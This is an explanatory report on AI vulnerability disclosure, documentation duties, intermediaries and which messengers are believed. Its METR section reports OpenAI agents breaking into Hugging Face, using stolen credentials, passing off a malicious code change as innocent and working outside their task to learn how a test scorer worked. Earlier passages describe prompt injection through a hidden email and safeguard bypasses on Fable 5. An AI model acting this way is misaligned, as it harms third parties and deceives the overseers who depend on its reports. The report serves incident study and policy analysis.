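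Google's security research team, Project Zero, is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that the deadline will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Unlike Anthropic, Project Zero will use one deadline for all flaws, because it thinks severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find them. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up" under Project Zero's new policy.

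Anthropic will agree on a different timetable for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard. It had also missed its old deadline for some high- and critical-severity flaws, which were still unpublished more than 90 days after it reported them. In November it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The delay probably protected users of those projects, but maintainers who expect an extension have less reason to hurry.

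### How much detail to release

A maintainer needs to know exactly where a flaw is and how to trigger it. A bank that uses the software needs to know only which product and version are affected, how serious the flaw is, and whether it can install a patch or switch something off in the meantime. Whoever finds the flaw can therefore give the maintainer all the details and publish only what the bank needs. This is harder before a patch exists, because even naming the product shows attackers where to look.

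Project Zero began testing an early notice in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team names the supplier, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). The Record reported that the team leaves out technical details, demonstration code and anything else it believes would substantially help someone find the flaw. A company that builds on the affected product can then ask its supplier about the fix and set aside staff to install it.

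Anthropic's ledger reveals less. Before a flaw becomes public, the ledger contains a *hash* of the details, a long code that a computer calculates from a text and that changes completely if anyone alters the text. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the company did not invent or change them after recording the hash. But defenders cannot act on the hash, because nobody can work out from it which product has the flaw.

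Secrecy also makes the warning harder to judge. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. The hashes only partly resolve this complaint. They can prove that Anthropic had written down a finding by a certain date, but outsiders can't tell whether the finding was correct or important until it is published.

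Withholding the technical details helps less once a patch is out, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what the maintainer fixed. Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, told TechTarget (*First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*) that a patch gives attackers "a complete blueprint". If a model can compare the versions in hours, Anthropic's 30-day wait mainly slows down less capable attackers, and a bank that delays updates for a month takes a considerable risk.

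### When the flaw is in a model

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw is in a particular piece of code that somebody maintains, and a patch removes it. Flaws in AI models seldom fit this description. Suppose an AI assistant follows instructions hidden in an email and leaks a customer's files. Three parties could act, and each has some reason to wait for the others. The model's developer could train it to resist such instructions, the company using the assistant could take away its access to the files, and the maker of the email program could filter out hidden text.

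Severity is also harder to judge for AI flaws than for ordinary software vulnerabilities, which security teams commonly rate from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. That score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and what damage would follow. There is no equally established score for, for example, a jailbreak that works once in 50 attempts and produces information partly available elsewhere.

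Amazon's report on Fable 5 in June shows what can happen without an agreed procedure. Amazon's researchers found ways around some of the model's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called senior officials, including the Treasury secretary. According to Hindustan Times, someone close to Anthropic said the government then demanded that the company withdraw the models within 90 minutes but didn't give details of the risk. Independent researchers later concluded that Amazon had not fully broken the safeguards or used the model to write attack code. By then, a federal directive had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. If Anthropic had received a technical report and a standard severity score, the government might still have made the same decision, but it and Anthropic would at least have been discussing the same flaw.

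Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. A researcher who reports one to a single developer leaves the others exposed, and if that developer publicly explains its fix, attackers can try the same jailbreak elsewhere. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot update their copies.

Existing reporting routes cover only parts of the problem. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers one form for reporting universal jailbreaks that give access to dangerous biological information, and directs reports of ordinary security flaws elsewhere. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers its own websites and applications. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software. None of the three describes how to warn every developer whose model shares a weakness.

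Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Outside researchers would report flaws in a standard format, making the flaws easier to reproduce and compare. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover flaws in models as well as in websites, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared coordination centre would send reports to the developers and others a flaw might affect.

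The centre would help most with shared flaws, because a researcher could file one report instead of guessing which models to test. It would also hold working attacks, so it would need strong security and a strict rule about who may read what. The American government's Gold Eagle programme does some of this work for companies, but an independent researcher who finds a jailbreak also needs a way to report it.

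### What developers must tell deployers

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can reduce many risks itself if it knows about them. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Developers must keep the documentation up to date, and it must help these companies understand what the model can and can't do. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk, the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models.

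Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, which are mostly practical. They include the model's intended tasks, the uses its developer permits, the formats it accepts, the tools needed to connect it to other software, and information about its training data. The list doesn't specifically include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers of systemic-risk models must document those results for the AI Office, which can request them. A company building a customer-service assistant could therefore receive everything on the list without learning how often the model ignores permission checks, unless the developer considers this a limitation of the model.

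The duty also leaves out many deployers. A bank whose employees use a finished chatbot is not building the model into a system of its own, so Article 53 gives it no right to the documentation. When a developer adds a warning to the documentation, only those who open it again will see it. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice promise to answer requests for further information within 14 days in normal circumstances, but a company can't make a request unless it knows what to ask.

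Contracts can close some of these gaps. European data-protection law already requires a supplier that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach to that customer without undue delay, so contracts usually include this. A deployer could ask for similar notice when the developer discovers that a model takes unauthorised actions, including which versions are affected and which settings to change. Large customers can probably negotiate this, but a small firm that accepts standard terms online has to rely on the developer's service notices, which mostly cover outages, new versions and the retirement of old models.

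There don't seem to be any surveys of how many deployers read this documentation or act on it. Developers could partly measure this from their own records. A developer that warns customers about one version of a model and recommends another could compare how many of them switch, and how quickly, with customers who have not yet received the notice.

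## Evaluators, institutes, journalists and campaigners as intermediaries

A hospital is more likely to hear about a dangerous model from a government institute, a newspaper or a trade body than from the developer's documentation. These intermediaries may have access to models or records that other outsiders can't see. They can verify the developer's claims and explain technical results to people who run hospitals or write laws. They may also have authority, so that a board that would ignore a blog post acts on a letter from a regulator.

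Relying on intermediaries has drawbacks. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to access a model must stay on good terms with that developer to be invited back. Checking takes time, and people remain at risk while it happens. People who simplify a result tend to drop its qualifications, and anyone who passes on findings chooses which ones to emphasise.

| Intermediary | Access to unreleased models | Main contribution | Main cost |
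|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | By agreement with developers | Tests with a government's authority behind them | Dependence on developers |
| Independent evaluators such as METR | By invitation | Verification | Dependence on developers |
| International AI Safety Report | None | A summary of research that ministers can cite | Delay |
| Frontier Model Forum | Through its member companies | Private exchange between developers | Outsiders may hear nothing |
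| Journalists | Usually none | Reach and translation | Lost qualifications |
| Campaign groups | Usually none | Conversations with lawmakers | Selective emphasis |

### Institutes and shared reports

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The American institute had much less start-up funding. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, while the British government gave AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, an initial £100 million in 2023.

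Both institutes have relied on voluntary agreements for access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test major new models before and after release. Even with such an agreement, an institute may not test the product the public gets. AISI, for example, couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. An institute may also lack influence over the decisions of the government it belongs to. In June 2026, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* called CAISI the most AI-literate part of the American government, but said it was unclear whether CAISI was involved in drafting the technical standards then under discussion.

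For the International AI Safety Report, experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio review existing research rather than test models. Ministers can cite the report's conclusions without relying on a company or a campaign group. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, doing so at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Kyle cited the report for the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves, then added that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. The quoted passage doesn't mention that the report also described experts as widely divided on how likely this was. Full editions come out only about once a year, which is too slow for warnings about newly released models.

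The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. If one company found a jailbreak that also worked on its competitors' models, the Forum could pass on the details faster and more safely than a public report could. But such information might embarrass the members, and deployers outside the Forum, such as hospitals, can't see what they share.

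### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR set out what an independent investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI on something much smaller.

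*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three investigators had to answer seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigators agreed not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies were effective.

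The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

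At first, OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily miss agents that did something else. After the investigators pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI provided a much broader set. The investigators tested this set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. This test is much better evidence of completeness than an assurance from OpenAI would have been.

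The investigators could not read everything, because each of them would have had to get through about 70 transcripts a day, and many were millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues caught this but expected they had missed other errors.

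Their most useful finding corrected OpenAI's explanation of the attack. OpenAI (2026) had written in its announcement of 21 July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a hacking test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the required answers. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up that check. The finding matters to anyone who runs similar tests because it suggests that hiding the answers better would probably not have prevented the attack.

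OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 passages of the models' original reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. The public version still quoted more of the models' reasoning than OpenAI's own report did. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a review on the discussion forum LessWrong, complains that the company quoted essentially none.

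Some commenters on LessWrong's copy of the METR report objected to calling the investigation independent. One argued that METR's access to future incidents depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Wijk and colleagues partly conceded this. They wrote that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

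The narrow scope was probably a bigger problem than the redactions. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that a monitoring tool had raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, and that on-call staff had traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. METR had agreed not to assess decisions like this one, but journalists were not bound by that agreement, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* put the early signs in its headline. This selective emphasis served readers well, because the missed alerts were among the most useful facts for other companies that run such tests.

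OpenAI said that the investigation had informed its own analysis, which makes it the clearest user of METR's findings. Newspapers reported the number of agents. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and marked this as her personal view. In September, The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* drew on the investigation and asked how far such incidents support claims that AI will become hard to control. It is unknown whether any hospital or bank changed its defences because of the report. OpenAI had reported the flaws directly to JFrog, which makes the software the agents had exploited to get out, so JFrog did not need to wait for the report.

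### From "hyperfocused" to "rogue"

Some details of METR's findings changed almost immediately in summaries. OpenAI had set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), a summary published the day after the report, gave the period as 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) used the same dates, so the press was not solely responsible for the simplification.

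The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the attack lasted six days and involved 700 agents "instead of one or two". But METR dated the start of the attack itself to 11 July, and it ended on the 13th. In July, OpenAI had referred to two models, not two agents, and one model can run as hundreds of agents at once. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* warns that readers may also misunderstand the larger numbers, taking "1,200 agents" to mean 1,200 separate AI systems.

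The word "rogue" changed the story more. OpenAI's July announcement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and never called them rogue. Yet *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company* (Sims, 2026) attributed the word to the company. So did The Western Journal's *OpenAI Admits AI Model Went Rogue in 'Unprecedented Cyber Incident'*, which put it next to a phrase OpenAI had used. The Week's *Rogue AI* added that OpenAI's technology had "a mind of its own". Sometimes the headline and the content differed in emphasis. In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, the guest stressed how weak OpenAI's monitoring had been.

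The day after the announcement, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" encourage groupthink, because few people can tell autonomy from a badly designed reward on a task the AI was told to do. She later argued in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that if the models seem to have intentions of their own, OpenAI can avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering and make its products look unstoppable.

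In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom defends the opposite reading, responding to Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor who told Live Science that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". Haggstrom accepts this but finds little comfort in it. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips destroys everything else to make more of them. It too sticks to the goal it was given, so an AI that never "goes rogue" in Buckley's sense can still be catastrophic. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, used "rogue" in a more ordinary way. He told AIhub (2026) that the models were rogue "in some sense", and compared them to a program that damages a computer's files before its owner can stop it.

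Much of the disagreement is about what the word implies. Khlaaf has good evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. The company dismissed the June alert and resumed hacking tests two days after taking a compromised system offline. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But her description of a task the AI was "given access to do" doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope. By August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

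A hospital deciding whether to let an agent use its network needs to know that the agent may go well beyond its instructions, and that ordinary precautions can make this less likely or catch it sooner. A headline about a rogue AI conveys only the first point, while one saying that the AI didn't go rogue may lead readers to think there is nothing to guard against.

News organisations have started to reconsider how they describe AI. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, quotes an early Associated Press remark that the director of *The Terminator* "did warn us". According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, the agency warned journalists in September against describing AI as if it were human. It advised them to report instead what a system does, how well it performs, who made it and whom it might affect.

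Research suggests that exaggeration in health news often begins in press releases. In a 2014 study in the *BMJ*, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described and 668 related news stories. 40% of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. For claims about cause and effect, the figures were 81% and 18%.

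If every release had led to the same number of stories, about a third of all stories would have exaggerated the advice (0.4 × 58% + 0.6 × 17% ≈ 33%), and about 70% of those would have followed an exaggerated release. The study was observational, so it can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration; a press officer and a journalist might independently overstate the same tempting result. But Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so an institute that keeps its qualifications in the press release probably loses little coverage. It still can't control the headlines, since "went rogue" spread without appearing in OpenAI's announcement.

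### ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers

Campaign groups can take warnings directly to lawmakers. ControlAI campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of UK legislatures, usually with a colleague. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez began with people known to be interested in AI. She then wrote to others without an introduction, followed up persistently and asked the people she met to suggest colleagues.

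One campaigner found that 80% to 85% of the lawmakers she spoke to were only somewhat familiar with AI, and few had staff with time to research it. She thought she lacked the authority to persuade them of an extinction risk herself, so she showed them a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, whose signatories included prominent scientists and the heads of leading AI companies. She also explained that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before people use them. She advised other campaigners to avoid dense technical detail, because lawmakers need to be able to repeat the argument.

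That advice makes a warning easier to pass on, but removes much of what a lawmaker would need to judge the warning. The sources García Martínez recommended all support ControlAI's case, as one would expect from a campaigner. Her briefings may still have made what lawmakers heard more balanced, since several told her that they mostly heard from technology companies about AI's benefits. A conversation can also reveal assumptions that someone writing a report would never learn about, such as one parliamentarian's belief that a company's board would stop any AI that posed unacceptable risks.

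About one in three of the lawmakers then publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, acknowledging an extinction risk from AI and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. Public support is better evidence of interest than a polite conversation, and outsiders can check it. But the count doesn't show how many lawmakers would have given their support without a briefing. Those who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are probably more concerned than those who ignore the invitation, and colleagues they recommend may share their views. If a quarter of the people García Martínez met would have signed after just reading the statement, the briefings added only about 8 percentage points.

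Experiments in other fields suggest that contacting politicians can work. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly selected Brazilian mayors to a session about research on tax reminder letters. Learning about the research made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomly assigned Michigan legislators to receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, and found that the calls raised support for it by about 12 points. Neither case is very close to ControlAI's, because the mayors learned about a cheap policy they could adopt themselves and the legislators heard from their own voters.

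ControlAI could test its briefings in a similar way. It could randomly choose half of the lawmakers who accept a meeting and brief them first, send the others only the statement, and count supporters in both groups before briefing the second half. With 35 people in each group, the test would have a fair chance of detecting a rise in support from 10% to 33%. It would probably miss an effect as small as the one in Brazil, so detecting one that small would require pooling results from several campaign groups or legislatures.

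## Which messengers are believed, and why

García Martínez doubted that lawmakers would accept an extinction risk on her word, so she showed them a statement signed by well-known scientists. Like those lawmakers, most people who receive a warning about AI can't repeat the tests behind it, so they have to judge the sender. The developer usually knows the most about its model but also earns money from it, so recipients may find a less informed messenger easier to believe.

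A recipient can have three separate grounds for believing a messenger. *Competence* is the ability to find out whether the danger is real, *honesty* is the willingness to report what one has found, and *shared interest* means that the messenger wants roughly what the recipient wants. A hospital could consider OpenAI highly competent and truthful in every sentence it publishes, yet still expect it to leave out anything that might lose it a sale.

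People distinguish between scientists' reliance on evidence and their concern for the public. *There is not one public*, a study of how Americans judge scientists, cites a 2016 Pew survey about climate research. In that survey, 32% of adults thought the best available science influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time, while 23% thought concern for the public's best interests did.

### Trusted and distrusted sources

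*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment on credibility, in which Yale students read identical articles attributed to different sources. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students were told it was by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy.

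Across four topics, the students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, answering 82% and 84% of the factual questions correctly. But after subtracting those who moved the other way, 23.0% changed their opinion towards the article's position when the article came from a trusted source, compared with 6.6% when it came from a distrusted one. In terms of the six steps from AISI's test to a safer bank, the source affected belief but not understanding.

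The main analysis covered only 61 students, and the effect varied. Oppenheimer was more persuasive than *Pravda*, by 36% to 0%, but a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* on the future of cinemas. Students' earlier opinions mattered about as much as the source. Among students reading a trusted source, 72% of those who already agreed with the conclusion thought the facts justified it, compared with 50% of the rest.

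Four weeks later, the students' scepticism towards the distrusted sources had faded. Psychologists call this the *sleeper effect*, and Hovland and Weiss thought it happens because people remember a message but stop connecting it with its source. Later researchers doubted the effect, partly because much of the change in such studies came from trusted sources losing influence. *Sleeper Effects*, an encyclopedia entry, cites a 2004 review that found the effect reliable under certain conditions, such as when people think hard about the message as they receive it. Although a developer can't count on it, a bank's security chief who dismisses the developer's warning in April might therefore take it more seriously in May.

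Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in competence, honesty and interests, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken came closer in 1978. They had students read a politician's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive when students believed that the politician had a business background, or that he was addressing the company's supporters, than when they believed he was an environmentalist addressing other environmentalists. Eagly and her colleagues distinguished two suspicions. A listener may think that a speaker's background has given him a one-sided view (*knowledge bias*), or that he knows better but is telling his audience what it wants to hear (*reporting bias*). Both suspicions weaken when a speaker says the opposite of what listeners expect.

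An AI company that calls its own product dangerous can gain credibility for speaking against its own interest, but only if the audience thinks the warning hurts the company, as a warning about faulty brakes would hurt a car maker. Someone who thinks "too dangerous to release" is a way to advertise a powerful model will assume the company is serving its own interest.

### Losing and regaining trust

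Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that conflicts over risk come less from public ignorance than from social changes that systematically destroy trust. In the survey behind this claim, people rated how much each of 45 imaginary news events at a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers (data available to researchers in Slovic, 1998, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*). Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it.

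Kasperson told the House science committee that only one of the trust-building events had even a moderate effect. In that event, an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists monitors the imaginary plant and can legally shut it down. METR and AISI examine models at the developers' invitation and have no such authority. If people judge AI companies as they judged the plant, letting an evaluator stop a release will win more trust than letting in more evaluators.

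Slovic's bad and good events weren't matched for size, so part of the difference may come from the choice of events. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) also complicates his claim. In its two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, people's reactions depended on how much they had trusted the industry beforehand as well as on whether the news was good or bad. This suggests that a trusted institute could remain trusted after some bad news, but it gives companies that start with almost no trust little reason for optimism.

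### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

AI companies are in that position in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, measures trust in the companies' leaders and views on the danger of AI. A Turkish newspaper report, Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, gives the sample size. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March, which included a question about shared interest. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September.

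| Poll | Adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Whether organisations that represent their interests are driving AI development | 5% yes, 47% no |
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none at all |
| Quinnipiac, September | 1,202 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
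| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 1,277 | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm | 73% worry that they have not |

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% must have given both answers. Between 64% and 99% of distrustful respondents were therefore concerned, so the totals don't establish whether distrustful people worry more or less than others.

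Somebody can be "somewhat concerned" that AI could "potentially" threaten humanity while thinking it very unlikely, so 73% is not the share who expect a catastrophe. But answers to other questions also show widespread worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents to an October AP-NORC poll chose "too fast".

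People can distrust the messenger and still believe in the danger. They may have learned about it elsewhere, for example from news of the Hugging Face attack. They may also fear AI because they distrust the people who control it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. People in the larger group may see reckless company leaders as part of the threat.

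*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated AI scientists below both climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI science was causing unintended consequences. People who hold this belief may fully accept an AI scientist's warning and trust the scientist less because of it.

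The Quinnipiac poll can't show which of these explanations is right, because it recorded opinions at one moment and did not vary what people had heard. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, noted that public fears about jobs and other harms mirror warnings from the industry. The public may have listened to the companies, or both may have reacted to the same products. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Yet six months of increasingly dramatic warnings don't seem to have changed the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 55% in Quinnipiac's March poll and 53% in September.

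A single question about "trust" hides differences between institutions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) treats trust in government, in industry and in AI itself as separate attitudes. People who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation, while those who trusted the industry were less likely to support it.

### Few experiments vary the messenger

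Testing whether the messenger matters requires giving randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed to a different source for each group. Very few researchers have done this for AI. The closest experiment concerns the environment, and no published experiment seems to compare a developer with an independent evaluator as the source of the same warning about a dangerous model.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to a control group or one of four short texts, which described AI as good or bad for the environment and came from a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The messenger made a statistically significant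 difference to only one of many outcomes, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't contradict Hovland and Weiss. A scientist and a journalist reporting scientists' findings differ far less in credibility than Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, and neither profits from the claim that AI uses a lot of electricity. Comparing OpenAI's chief executive with AISI would test much more directly whether honesty and shared interest affect who is believed.

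Other experiments on AI risk have varied the message rather than the messenger. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested themes on 1,063 people and found that harm to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk the least. *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk* describes a study that questioned Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw news articles or videos, and it didn't compare messengers either. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund, set out a plan to test different harms and claimed that virtually no empirical research existed on mobilising people around AI.

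Focus groups offer limited evidence about which messengers are believed. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played conservative and liberal men and women a script about AI risk that relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found the script fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of. With this version, participants found the catastrophic risks much more plausible.

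An event people can picture may well persuade them more than a distrusted executive's opinion. But Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random, and it changed other arguments between the rounds. The August script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made some listeners less wary.

Researchers could test the messenger's effect properly and at low cost. They could tell security managers that AISI's result on Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, AISI or a former employee, then ask whether they believed it and what they would do. Detecting a rise in belief from 50% to 60% would take about 390 people for each messenger. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the result was AISI's.

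### How far a warning should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why a competent messenger can still be unpersuasive. It combines the probability of danger before the warning with how often the messenger warns when a model is dangerous and how often the messenger warns when a model is safe.

Take a hospital that thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A company would warn in 90% of dangerous cases but also in 60% of safe ones, perhaps because warnings attract attention. After it warns, the probability of danger is

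(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%.

An evaluator is less thorough and warns in only 80% of dangerous cases, but it also warns in only 10% of safe ones. Its warning raises the probability to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%.

| Messenger (all rates invented) | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
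|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Evaluator | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Lifelong sceptic | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4% |

The value of a warning depends on how much more often the messenger warns when there is a danger than when there is none. Suppose a company is 1.5 times as likely to warn when there is a danger, and an evaluator is 8 times as likely. Even if the company misses fewer dangers, its warning is worth less because it so often warns when nothing is wrong. Better tests can help a messenger catch more dangers, but how often it gives false warnings also depends on its honesty and interests. These ratios are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the warning rates of any real messenger.

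A self-interested warning is still some evidence of danger. It should lower the hospital's estimate only if the company warns more often when its models are safe than when they are dangerous, and few critics claim this. If the company and the evaluator both warn after separate tests, the estimate should rise to 57%. But if the evaluator only repeats the company's results, its warning adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 14%.

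The same rule gives a rational basis for Slovic's asymmetry. If an honest company conceals one serious incident in 100 and a dishonest one conceals half, a single discovered cover-up multiplies the odds that a company is dishonest by 50. A candid report only about doubles the odds that it is honest, because even the dishonest company reports half its incidents. The company would need about six candid reports to make up for one cover-up.

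### Do companies warn in order to sell?

On 27 September 2026, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported what analysts and former insiders think AI companies gain from warning about their own products. Her report, which Broadband Breakfast published as *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, contains several different charges.

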